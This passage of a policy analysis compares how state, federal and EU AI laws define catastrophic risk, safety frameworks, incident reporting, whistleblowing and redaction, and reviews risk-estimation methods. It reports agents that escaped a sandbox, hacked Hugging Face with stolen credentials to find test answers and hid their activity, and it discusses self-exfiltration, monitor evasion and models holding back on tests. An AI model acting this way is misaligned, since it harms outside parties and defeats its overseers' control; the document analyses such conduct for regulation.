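The FRONTIER Act's definition may be narrower than California's in one respect. If someone released an open-weight model that gives dangerous help with pathogens, a later developer couldn't use that release as an excuse under California's law, because the exclusion for public information doesn't cover information available only from other AI models. The FRONTIER Act copies the exclusion, but its weapons test separately requires help that isn't publicly available. A later developer could argue that the open-weight model had already made the help public. Congress could close this gap by adding California's phrase about other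 models to the weapons test.

### Systemic risk in the EU

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) defines systemic risk without setting a minimum number of casualties. The risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models and able to spread at scale through the chain of businesses that build on them. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

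The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, is more specific. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offense; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists major accidents, threats to critical sectors and harm to democratic processes as examples. A signatory must keep adding safeguards until it judges every risk acceptable.

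| | California, New York, Illinois | FRONTIER Act | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of harm | More than 50 people or $1 billion | Same | No figure; significant impact on the EU market |
| Single incident | Required | Required | Not required |
| Weapons | Expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Help not publicly available, including with cyber weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyber offense |
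| Loss of control | Only if it could lead to harm of that size | Same | Always assessed |
| Manipulation, harm to democracy | Not listed | Not listed | Included |

The European definition covers much more and gives developers much less guidance on which harms fall outside it. A company and a regulator can disagree about whether an effect on "society as a whole" is significant, but not about whether a number exceeds 50.

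### Three cases

The American threshold counts only damage to or loss of property. A cyberattack that costs a shipping company and its customers $1.2 billion may therefore fall well short of it if $300 million of the cost is ruined equipment and data and $900 million is lost sales. The laws don't specify whether lost income counts as lost property.

If the whole $1.2 billion is property damage, coverage depends on who directed the attack. All the American texts cover an attack that an AI agent ran alone. If a criminal directed the model at each step, California's definition probably doesn't apply, because the criminal's direction counts as human oversight. The FRONTIER Act's reference to cyber weapons would cover this second case if the model's help wasn't publicly available. That addition matters a good deal, because criminals using AI as a tool are a more familiar danger than AI systems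 attacking on their own. The EU Code requires developers to assess cyber offense whoever directs the attack.

If AI agents acting without supervision committed 300,000 frauds, each costing the victim $8,000, the total loss would be $2.4 billion, twice the damage of the cyberattack. Theft by false pretense is on the American list, so the American definition would cover these frauds if they counted as one incident. A prosecutor could plausibly argue that they did if one group launched all the agents in one campaign. But if thousands of unconnected criminals used the same model over a year, their frauds would be very hard to call a single incident, and the definition wouldn't cover them.

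The EU definition fits the frauds better because it covers harm that spreads at scale. But it also requires the risk to be specific to the most advanced models, so a developer could deny that the risk was systemic if a small, cheap model could have run the same frauds.

In the third case, which involves no attack, companies and governments hand more and more decisions to AI systems over ten years because the systems decide better than people do. Eventually people can no longer understand those decisions or take them back. *STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) describes a range of pathways to loss of control, from such gradual disempowerment to rapid self-exfiltration, in which a model copies itself out of its developer's reach. A contributor to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* on loss of control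 considers slow loss the most dangerous kind, because people may not notice until it is too late.

The American definition almost completely misses the case where people hand control to AI systems. There is no single incident, nobody can count the victims, and the systems may not have evaded control, since people gave it to them. The EU Code does better because it always lists loss of control as a risk, with no minimum number of deaths. But under the Code, each developer assesses its own models. If a dozen companies' systems together displace human judgment, each company can say, perhaps honestly, that it contributed little.

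### Existential risk

SB 53 doesn't mention existential risk or human extinction. Its findings come closest by listing loss of control among the possible catastrophic risks of advanced AI. The New York, Illinois and EU definitions don't mention extinction either, and no frontier law in force appears to use it as a legal test.

The laws cover some existential disasters as extreme cases of the catastrophes they define. An engineered pandemic that could kill everyone meets California's definition once it has killed or seriously injured more than 50 people, provided that a model gave expert-level help. An attack by an AI system that evades control meets it at the same threshold. But the definition adds no duties for higher death tolls, even in the billions. SB 53 lets a developer set several tiers of danger in its framework. A company could use the top tier for threats to humanity as a whole,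 but isn't required to.

Other existential risks fall outside the definition. Humanity could permanently lose its prospects without a mass-casualty event, through gradual disempowerment or under a government that used AI to make itself impossible to remove. If the US government did this lawfully, the exclusion for federal activity would also apply.

Even for the disasters the laws cover, a developer might say that extinction isn't a "foreseeable and material" risk of its model. The House of Lords Library reports that experts disagree about when, if ever, active loss of control will become a significant risk, and about whether superintelligence could be an existential risk. A developer could cite that disagreement to leave extinction out of its assessments, though it would still have to assess smaller disasters that begin in the same way.

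### Weighing benefits against extinction

SB 53 lets developers decide how much catastrophic risk to tolerate. The FRONTIER Act would set a standard called "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Safeguards meet it if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and magnitude of both. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Lori Trahan's office describes this as the benchmark for the independent verification organizations that would assess the very largest developers.

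The most natural way to apply the standard is to compare expected values. Take a model with anticipated benefits of $20 billion, and value each life at $10 million, a round figure of the order that US agencies use. If everyone now alive died, the loss would be:

8 × 10^9 people × $10^7 = $8 × 10^16

The benefits outweigh the risk only if the probability of extinction is below:

(2 × 10^10) ÷ (8 × 10^16) = 2.5 × 10^-7, or one in four million

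If the assessor puts the probability of extinction at one in a million, the expected loss is $80 billion and the model fails. At one in ten million, the expected loss is $8 billion and the model passes. Nobody can estimate the risk of extinction from a particular model that finely, and experts' estimates for AI in general differ by far more than a factor of ten.

The bill also leaves open whether future generations count. If the assessor counts a hundred future people for every person alive today, the acceptable probability falls to about one in 400 million. If the loss of humanity's future is infinitely bad, as some philosophers think, any model with a chance of causing that loss fails. An assessor could therefore reach almost any verdict by choosing among defensible assumptions.

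The test would also allow more risk from models with larger expected benefits. A model expected to produce $2 trillion in medical advances could pass with a one in 40,000 chance of causing human extinction. Everyone would bear that risk, though much of the benefit would go to the model's developer and customers.

The arithmetic also gives odd results for smaller disasters. An incident that kills 100 people and destroys $2 billion in property costs $3 billion on these figures, so the $20 billion model would pass even if that incident were certain to happen. Once benefits exceed risks, the standard doesn't require any further safeguard, even one that would halve the remaining danger for a few million dollars. A sensible assessor would refuse to approve such a model, but would have to base the refusal on something other than the definition.

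The standard has advantages over what the states have. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that champions independent verification, likes that it holds developers and verifiers to one public goal. Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that Congress would be wrong to write today's technical safety criteria into a statute, because they would soon be out of date. Both points support a general goal with methods that can change, but neither requires the goal to be a comparison of benefits and risks.

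For extinction, a ceiling on probability would make more sense, combined with a duty to take any further precaution whose burden is small compared with the danger it removes. A ceiling would still depend on uncertain estimates, but a developer couldn't raise it by predicting larger profits. The under secretary might try to add one through the rules for verification organizations, but a developer that exceeded it could object that Congress had asked only whether benefits outweigh risks. Putting the ceiling in the bill itself would make it harder to challenge.

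### Banning superintelligence

The Sanders–Casar bill avoids this weighing by banning artificial superintelligence outright. The summary from Sanders's office, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives two definitions of the term, and it would be illegal to develop or deploy a system that meets either one.

One covers a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The word "matches" is a problem because the definition doesn't specify which humans, and today's best models arguably already match a typical person across a broad range of tasks. The press release, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, instead refers to systems that "surpass human intelligence", a much higher bar. The bill would ban either a future technology or products that people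 use every day, depending on the wording.

The other definition is closer to existential risk than anything in the enacted laws. It covers systems capable of planning and carrying out "the disempowerment of humanity", including by overthrowing or undermining the US government. The harm doesn't have to come from one incident or reach a minimum number of victims, and a developer couldn't defend such a system by pointing to its benefits. Because it would be unsafe to let a system try to disempower humanity, regulators would have to infer whether it could from lesser abilities, such as resisting shutdown or hacking without permission.

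The bill would pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had set up rules and a review process. The agency would monitor frontier systems throughout their life, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. A board of AI experts would advise it. Individuals who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty", presumably forced dissolution. By comparison, California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

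Such severe penalties would worsen the problem Ball and Ramakrishnan identified with capability triggers by giving developers a strong reason not to discover that their models qualified. Agency monitoring would help only if staff could examine models before release without relying on the company's own tests. The bill would also direct the US government to seek international agreements, since a domestic ban wouldn't stop foreign laboratories.

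### Fixed numbers and acting in time

According to MultiState, the first version of New York's RAISE Act would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. The Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* objected that this gave the attorney general extraordinary discretion to decide what was unreasonable. A figure such as 50 people limits that discretion and is as clear to a company as it is to a prosecutor. But it settles only how bad the harm must be, and the terms "foreseeable" and "material" remain as open to argument as "unreasonable" was.

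Harm figures also go out of date more slowly than compute thresholds, because 50 deaths are equally serious whatever the state of the technology. Inflation at 3 percent would cut the real value of $1 billion by about a quarter in ten years, making the law slightly stricter. It seems reasonable that California's annual review covers the definitions of frontier models and developers but not the harm figures.

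Developers must plan for catastrophes that are merely foreseeable, so the usual criticism that such high numbers make the law act too late is partly mistaken when aimed at the definition. It is fairer when aimed at the provisions that depend on harm having happened. While SB 53 was before the legislature, amendments limited some categories of critical safety incident to those that cause harm, according to the California State Assembly. In the final law, losing control of a frontier model counts as an incident in its own right only if someone dies or is injured.

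OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face shows a drawback of that change. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand agents escaped containment, hacked Hugging Face and tried to hide what they were doing. No injuries were reported. Even if California's compute threshold had covered the model, the loss of control alone wouldn't have qualified, although the agents' deception might have under a separate category. The FRONTIER Act drops the injury requirement, so a similar escape by a frontier model would count even if it hurt nobody.

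Fathom criticizes the FRONTIER Act, saying government needs more ways to make companies fix weak safeguards early, not only once a catastrophe is "imminent", the bill's trigger for emergency orders. Lowering the threshold from 50 people to 10 would do little to solve this problem. A regulator can learn as much about a model from a near miss with no casualties as from a disaster, but can use that information only if the law treats loss of control as serious before anyone is hurt.

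## What developers must write, publish and report

Suppose a developer with $2 billion in annual revenue trains the example model from earlier, using 1.2 × 10^26 operations. Its own staff start using the model in March 2027, and customers get access on June 1. The company is a large frontier developer under the laws of California, New York and Illinois, and the EU's duties for models with systemic risk also apply to it. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act as introduced, the company would have similar federal duties.

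### The safety framework

The company should have published a safety framework before its staff start using the model. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists ten subjects for the framework to cover. They include the capability thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards that apply above those thresholds, and the security of unreleased weights. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

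New York uses the same ten subjects but requires the company to describe them "in detail", according to the amended text from the New York State Senate. Illinois copied California's list, but its framework requirement does not start until January 1, 2028, under the act published by the Illinois General Assembly. Both states also require large developers to file a statement naming their owners and contacts before they develop or run a frontier model in the state.

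Under the FRONTIER Act, the framework would be due a year after enactment or 90 days after a company first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The under secretary of commerce would set minimum requirements for frameworks by regulation, a power that SB 53 doesn't give any California agency. The U.S. House text would require developers to review the results of "such mitigation" before release, but the phrase refers to nothing because the text leaves out SB 53's item on applying mitigations.

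In the EU, the company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will pass 10^25 operations. If it has signed the Code of Practice, it must also complete its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release. The Commission's AI Office gets an unredacted copy of the framework.

### Following a framework and being safe

The three state laws require the company to follow its framework, but they don't require the framework to be adequate. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) noted that SB 53 sets no particular standards for these disclosures. The law only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks.

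A developer's framework might allow release if a model correctly answers fewer than 60 percent of a set of questions about pathogens. If the model scores 55 percent and the developer releases it, the developer has complied, even though virologists might think the test worthless. A competitor that promises a month of testing by ten virologists but stops after two weeks to meet a launch date has broken the law, even though it knows far more about its model's dangers than the first developer does. Companies therefore have a reason to promise little or to word their promises vaguely.

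Developers can also change what they promised. If the first model had scored 63 percent, the developer could have raised its limit to 70 the day before release and published the new version up to 30 days later. The attorney general could argue that a developer must follow the published version until it publishes another. That seems the better reading, but the law's text doesn't settle the question.

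The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain red lines, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. SB 53 allows a company to drop such a promise from its framework if it publishes a justification.

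Even so, a duty to follow the framework is easier to enforce than a general duty to be safe. The attorney general can show that a company skipped a promised test, and doesn't have to prove that the model was dangerous. SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or about a large developer's compliance with its framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The FRONTIER Act bans only knowingly false statements in the report that accompanies a release.

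The EU's AI Act imposes safety duties on developers, because the Commission can find that a developer has done too little to mitigate systemic risks or secure its model. The FRONTIER Act would require an outside party to judge whether a developer's safety measures are adequate, but only for very large developers.

### Risk assessment and the release report

The state laws let the company choose its tests. By June 1 it must publish a transparency report with basic facts about the model, such as its intended uses and any restrictions on them. Because the company is a large developer, it must also summarize in the report its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role outside evaluators played. The company can put all of this in a system card, the document that major laboratories already publish with a new model.

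Developers in the smaller tier have to publish much less. In the three states, the $3 billion laboratory from the earlier example would have to list its model's languages and intended uses, but could leave out catastrophic risk.

The report is due at release, so outsiders can't examine it before customers have the model. In the EU, signatories to the Code give the AI Office a much fuller report on the model's risks and safeguards, but also generally not until the model goes on the market.

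A limited release can also trigger the duty. Under the state laws, a company deploys a model by making it available to any third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Giving the model to a dozen banks in April would therefore bring the deadline forward from June. The FRONTIER Act would let the company postpone publication while a deployment remained confidential for security reasons, if it sent the report to the under secretary.

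### Summaries of internal use

Between March and June, the company's own staff are the model's only users. Every three months, large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. If the company filed its last summary on March 1, just before its staff got the model, the next would be due on June 1, the day of release. California lets the developer choose another reasonable schedule, while New York, Illinois and the FRONTIER Act require the agency's agreement.

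The word "any" creates a weakness. Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that if a company must report only the assessments it makes, and the law sets no minimum, it has a reason to skip them or do them less rigorously. The state laws require the framework to describe how the company assesses internal use, so a company that skipped assessments altogether would probably break its own rules, but it could still write a framework that promises only very thin assessments.

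California and Illinois also restrict internal-use summaries to staff who need to know. Their laws let officials pass incident reports to the federal government, but don't extend that permission to the summaries. New York lets its office share both. Arnold and Llerena consider the restrictions a mistake, because the summaries may contain the earliest evidence of a threat to national security.

### Incident reports

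If something goes wrong in July, the law that applies determines whether the company has to report it and by when.

| Law or proposal | Deadline for an incident report | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | Loss of control reportable without injury | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days after discovery | 24 hours | No | $1 million per violation |
| New York | 72 hours after reasonable belief | 24 hours | No | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
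| Illinois | 72 hours after reasonable belief | 24 hours | No | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| FRONTIER Act | 72 hours after reasonable belief | 24 hours | Yes | $1 million per violation per day |
| EU AI Act and Code | 2 to 15 days after awareness, depending on the harm | No separate deadline | Depends on the harm; serious cybersecurity breaches count | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

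The 24-hour report goes to the police or another suitable authority. The Illinois penalties come from the engrossed bill published by the Illinois General Assembly.

The 72-hour reporting period can start before the company has finished investigating. If the company sees logs at 9 a.m. on Monday that give it good reason to believe an incident has occurred, it must report the incident by 9 a.m. on Thursday, even if its engineers are still working out the cause.

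If a foreign intelligence service copied the model's weights, the company wouldn't have to report the theft in any of the three states unless it led to death or injury. By then the thieves could have been running the model for months. The FRONTIER Act would require the company to report the theft itself within 72 hours, and the EU Code gives signatories five days.

The penalties differ even more. If the company filed a required report 30 days late, California could seek at most $1 million for that violation. Under the FRONTIER Act, each late day counts as a separate violation, so the maximum would be $30 million. The EU ceiling for a company with $2 billion in turnover is $60 million. A first offense would probably cost much less than these maximums.

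The state laws also have a gap for smaller frontier developers. The $3 billion laboratory must publish a basic transparency report and report critical safety incidents, but the penalty clauses apply only to *large* frontier developers. For violations of SB 53, the state might find another law to use, such as one on unfair competition. The FRONTIER Act's penalties would apply to all frontier developers.

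### The Hugging Face breach under each law

The evaluation that led to the Hugging Face breach tested hacking ability, so OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. It had confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. According to KQED, the models found a previously unknown flaw in the one service that connected the sandbox to outside software libraries. They then moved through OpenAI's research network to a machine with internet access, and used stolen credentials to look for the test's answers at Hugging Face. They also compromised a customer of Modal Labs, according to a Reuters report listed in the AI Incident Database.

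The attack took place on July 11, 2026, ten days before OpenAI announced its role, according to Covino, Mittelsteadt and O’Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*. Only California's state law was in effect at the time. Leaving aside its compute threshold, the open question is whether the breach fits the law's deception category, the only one of four kinds of critical safety incident that doesn't require death, injury or catastrophic harm. It has several elements:

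- the model used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring
- this happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behavior
- the behavior demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk

KQED went too far in reporting that the law expressly excludes the sort of evaluation OpenAI was running. The exclusion covers tests designed to elicit the deception itself. Arnold and Llerena note that OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking in a controlled environment and apparently hadn't planned for an attack on a real company.

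Arnold and Llerena are less sure about deception, since the models may have just been using every available means to solve the task. Axios' later report that the agents tried to hide what they were doing makes deception more plausible. Arnold and Llerena think increased catastrophic risk is the hardest element to meet, because the incident caused little financial harm and was far from a mass-casualty event.

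The case for reporting is somewhat stronger than they suggest. SB 53 lists an unsupervised cyberattack as one of the routes to catastrophe, and these models carried one out against a real company. But the statute doesn't specify how large an increase in risk is material, or what to compare it with, and OpenAI could reasonably have concluded it had no duty to report.

New York and Illinois define the incident the same way, so their laws would have left the same doubt but set a shorter deadline. The FRONTIER Act doesn't require an injury for loss of control, so it would have removed most of that doubt. If OpenAI had known enough on July 16, when Hugging Face disclosed the attack, its federal report would have been due on July 19. The date OpenAI made the connection isn't public, though KQED reports that Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion days earlier.

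The EU Code, which OpenAI has signed, requires signatories to file a first report within five days of learning that their model played a role in a serious cybersecurity breach. Whether this duty applied here depends partly on the dispute over the AI Act's research exemption.

A mandatory report might have added little to what OpenAI announced voluntarily. California requires the report to include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" and whether the event involved internal use. Arnold and Llerena ask how hard the sandbox was to escape, what instructions the models had, how long OpenAI took to notice and whether it had seen similar behavior before. An expert would need those answers to tell a badly built sandbox from an alarming new ability. The FRONTIER Act would let the under secretary require more detail by regulation.

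OpenAI promised a public technical report after a review with external advisers, according to Fortune (2026). In August, OpenAI staff told a security conference that the models had worked together through message boards (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). California doesn't specifically ask for that kind of information on its incident form.

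### Whistleblowers

An employee may know about a danger that the company doesn't have to report or has chosen not to report. SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing a "covered employee" who warns the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk.

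The whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They don't cover contractors, or an engineer on another team who sees something alarming. Employees outside this group can rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of legal violations, but many dangerous acts by a frontier developer are legal.

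Whistleblower protection is in one respect broader than the reporting duties. The whistleblower chapter defines catastrophic risk using the term "foundation models", which has no compute threshold. The law could therefore protect a covered employee who warns about a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations, as long as the company has also trained a model with more than 10^26. The company would not have to write a framework or report incidents for the smaller model.

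Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for employees' warnings, give the employee who raised a warning monthly updates, and share the warnings with officers and directors every quarter. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the warning contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the warning. The court can award attorney's fees.

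The engrossed Illinois bill copies most of these protections and also protects reports to the state's emergency management agency. It leaves out California's rules on proof and fees, so an employee who wanted to sue would have to rely on Illinois's general Whistleblower Act. New York's RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act have no whistleblower section. New York's general labor law fills part of the gap by protecting workers who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

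The EU's general whistleblower directive covers breaches of the AI Act and protects contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. It also protects people who go public, but only in limited circumstances, such as when authorities have failed to act. SB 53 doesn't protect an employee who takes evidence to a journalist or an outside scientist.

### What redaction leaves for outside experts

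The American laws let a developer black out parts of its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must generally describe what kind of material it removed and why. In the three states, it must keep the full text for five years.

Some redactions are sensible. Suppose the example company tested whether its model could help beginners make a pathogen more transmissible. Naming the steps where the model helped would give terrorists useful information. But without the steps, a biologist who reads in the public report that the model passed can't tell whether the test covered the difficult parts of the work or only what any textbook explains.

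California doesn't require the company to send the redacted passages to the state either. An investigator could presumably demand them later, which may be why the five-year rule exists, but would first need a reason to investigate. The FRONTIER Act would require the company to send the under secretary an unredacted copy of any document it redacted under the bill's transparency rules. This seems a clear improvement, because someone outside the company could then check whether a redaction hid a danger or an embarrassment.

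The EU's regulator receives even more information, while the public may receive less. Under the Code, developers give the AI Office their framework and model report without redactions, except those required by national security law. They publish only summaries, and only where these are needed to assess or mitigate systemic risk.

The public doesn't get even a redacted version of incident reports or internal-use summaries, which all three states exempt from public-records requests. An outside expert with no government role or contract with the developer therefore has to work from published frameworks, release reports and whatever the company volunteers. These may be enough to spot a missing test or a broken promise, but they are rarely enough to estimate how dangerous a model is.

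### California's first year

California has set up a confidential online portal where developers and members of the public can report incidents, according to the state Office of Emergency Services' *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Hugging Face could presumably have used it to report the attack. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's.

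Nobody outside government can yet check how many incidents companies have reported through the portal. The office's first annual report is due on January 1, 2027, and the attorney general must begin reporting on employees' warnings the same day. Both reports will contain only anonymized, combined information. Because there are so few large developers, even an anonymous account of one serious incident might identify the company, so officials may have to leave out the details that experts would most want.

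The count will also miss anything outside the definition. KQED found that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed containment failures, but other developers may have had failures they didn't disclose.

In an early dispute over a safety framework, critics accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaking SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without following its own safety plan, according to Intelligibberish's *OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law* (2026). OpenAI had rated the model as high-risk in cybersecurity, and the two sides disagreed about which safeguards that rating required. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, complained that OpenAI was calling its criteria ambiguous instead of admitting that it hadn't followed the plan.

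That remains an allegation, and only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. But it shows how vague wording can protect a company. SB 53's good-faith exception covers misleading statements but not failures to follow the framework, so OpenAI couldn't use it to excuse a clear breach. Before finding a breach, though, a court would have to decide what OpenAI had promised in the framework it wrote.

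OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. But in August 2026, after the Hugging Face breach, it asked California to go beyond disclosure and require companies to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to meet stronger security standards throughout development. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules might be needed but could also protect OpenAI from smaller competitors that can't afford to comply.

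Kimura's concern is a good reason to limit the new duties to large developers, as SB 53 already does with frameworks, but a weaker reason to reject them altogether. OpenAI's models escaped during development, before the release report was due. The framework duty would have helped only if OpenAI had promised adequate containment. In September, lawmakers from California, New York and Illinois called on the leading companies to form an industry-wide safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

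## How experts estimate risks that have never occurred

Even with a developer's full test results, an outside panel assessing a frontier model would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that no AI model has yet caused. Insurers can price fire cover using records of many houses and fires, but the panel would have no comparable record and would have to rely on indirect evidence and its members' judgment.

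### Capability tests

Developers mostly test what a model can do and compare the results with a threshold they set beforehand. For example, a developer might add safeguards once a model enables more than 10 of 100 beginner teams to complete a dangerous laboratory step. People who disagree about AI in general can still agree on whether a model crossed such a threshold.

The test measures only ability, but the chance of a disaster also depends on how many people would try to cause one and what else might stop them. A model can also score below its real ability because the testers prompted it poorly or because it recognized the test and held back.

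Tests that find no failures can only put an upper limit on a model's failure rate. If a model behaves safely in all of *n* independent trials, the testers can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. At that confidence level, it takes about 300 trials without a failure to show that the rate is below 1 percent, and about three million to show that it is below one in a million. A model that fails once in a million requests and handles a billion requests a day would still fail about a thousand times a day.

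*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a way to estimate risk from capability test scores. The method breaks a scenario into parameters, such as the chance that an attacker completes a given step, and pairs each one with a capability test. Experts then estimate what value each parameter would take at each level of capability because, according to the paper, the links between capability and harm are too complex for a direct formula.

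### Fault trees and the Reactor Safety Study

A fault tree starts with the disaster and works backward through the failures that could produce it. If either of two rare failures would be enough, their probabilities roughly add. If both have to happen, and they are independent, the probabilities multiply.

Suppose an AI agent can escape only if its sandbox has a flaw and the monitoring system misses the attempt. Engineers estimate the chance of each failure at 1 percent. If the failures are independent, the chance of escape is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. But an agent skilled enough to find the flaw may also be good at hiding from the monitor. If the monitor misses half of such attempts, the chance of escape is 0.01 × 0.5, or one in 200, fifty times higher.

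Nuclear engineers faced the same difficulty. In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineering professor at MIT, to estimate the chance of a major reactor accident. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, he proposed calculating and combining the probabilities of many chains of component failures. The resulting *Reactor Safety Study*, published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1975, put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year, or about one melt every 200 years across 100 reactors.

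The Nuclear Regulatory Commission set up a review group in July 1977 after letters from Representative Morris Udall, according to its *NRC Statement on Risk Assessment and the Reactor Safety Study Report* (1979). The group's seven members, chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis, held a wide range of views on nuclear safety.

Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, considered the fault-tree method sound. They couldn't tell whether the probabilities in Rasmussen's study were too high or too low, but they were sure that its error bounds were "greatly understated". Rasmussen's team had too little data, used some wrong statistical methods and dealt poorly with common-cause failures, in which one event disables several safeguards. The team also gave no credit for operators' ability to improvise during an accident,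 which tended to make its risk estimates too high.

Reviewers could hardly follow the study's calculations, which made it difficult to check. The Executive Summary, which was the part politicians and the public read, played down both the consequences of an accident and the uncertainty of the estimates. In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew any endorsement of the summary and agreed that the study's peer review had been inadequate.

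The power industry's research institute, EPRI, had also reviewed the study. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argues that the study's figures were most likely quite pessimistic, and that if they were optimistic, it was by less than a factor of four. So even after years of expert review, specialists disagreed about whether anyone could tell if the main number was too high or too low.

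The study did better at ranking risks. Rasmussen's team found that small coolant leaks, human errors and transients (disturbances to normal operation, such as a failed pump) contributed a lot to the overall danger. Lewis and colleagues complained that the commission's research and regulation didn't adequately reflect this. Ten weeks after the commission's statement, part of a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted because of a combination of a transient, a small leak through a stuck valve and operators' mistakes.

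AI developers who draw fault trees have a harder job than Rasmussen did. He had operating records for pumps and valves, and he didn't have to account for parts that might search for ways around the safeguards, as an AI system might. A fault tree can still show developers where several safeguards depend on the same assumption, even when nobody can credibly estimate the probability of failure.

### Safety cases

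A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It starts with a main claim, such as "this model will not escape during testing", and divides it into smaller claims with evidence for each. The developer might argue that the model lacks the skill to break out, citing hacking tests, or that the controls would stop it anyway, citing attempts by a hostile team to defeat them. If a later test shows that the model has the skill, reviewers know the whole case now depends on the controls.

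Britain began requiring safety cases from offshore oil operators after the Piper Alpha platform fire killed 167 people in 1988. The method suits new technology because it doesn't need a long accident record. But the developer usually writes the case and wants it to conclude that the technology is safe. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people preparing its safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. An expert panel could guard against this by having some members write a case that the model is dangerous.

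### Structured elicitation

When test results and failure records are not enough to estimate a risk, experts have to give a numerical estimate based on judgment. Structured elicitation methods collect these estimates more carefully than an informal discussion does. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers, so reputation alone can't sway the group. To reduce overconfidence, a variant of Delphi called the IDEA protocol asks each expert for a range as well as a best guess.

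The mathematician Roger Cooke added a test of the experts. They answer questions from their field whose answers the organizers already know, and the estimates of those who do better get more weight. Hanea and Nane explain in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model* that the weights combine a calibration score, which measures statistical accuracy, and an information score, which rewards narrow ranges. Without the information score, an expert could do well by giving ranges too wide to be useful.

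Suppose a panel wants to know how likely a model is to enable more than 10 out of 100 teams of beginners to complete the dangerous laboratory step. Three experts first answer ten questions about past laboratory trials. For each question, they give a low figure that the true answer has a 5 percent chance of falling below, a middle figure that it is equally likely to fall above or below, and a high figure that it has a 5 percent chance of exceeding. These figures divide the possible answers into four ranges. Over many questions, a well-calibrated expert's ranges would contain 5, 45, 45 and 5 percent of the true answers.

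| | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers in each range, lowest to highest | 1, 4, 5, 0 | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 3, 2, 2, 3 |
| Calibration score | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.002 |
| Information score (assumed) | 0.9 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| Calibration × information | 0.61 | 0.15 | Excluded |
| Weight | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Estimated chance that more than 10 teams succeed | 5% | 20% | 80% |

To get the calibration score, the organizers compare the share of answers in each range with the expected share. For Expert B:

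0.2 ln(0.2/0.05) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.45) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.45) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.05) ≈ 0.311

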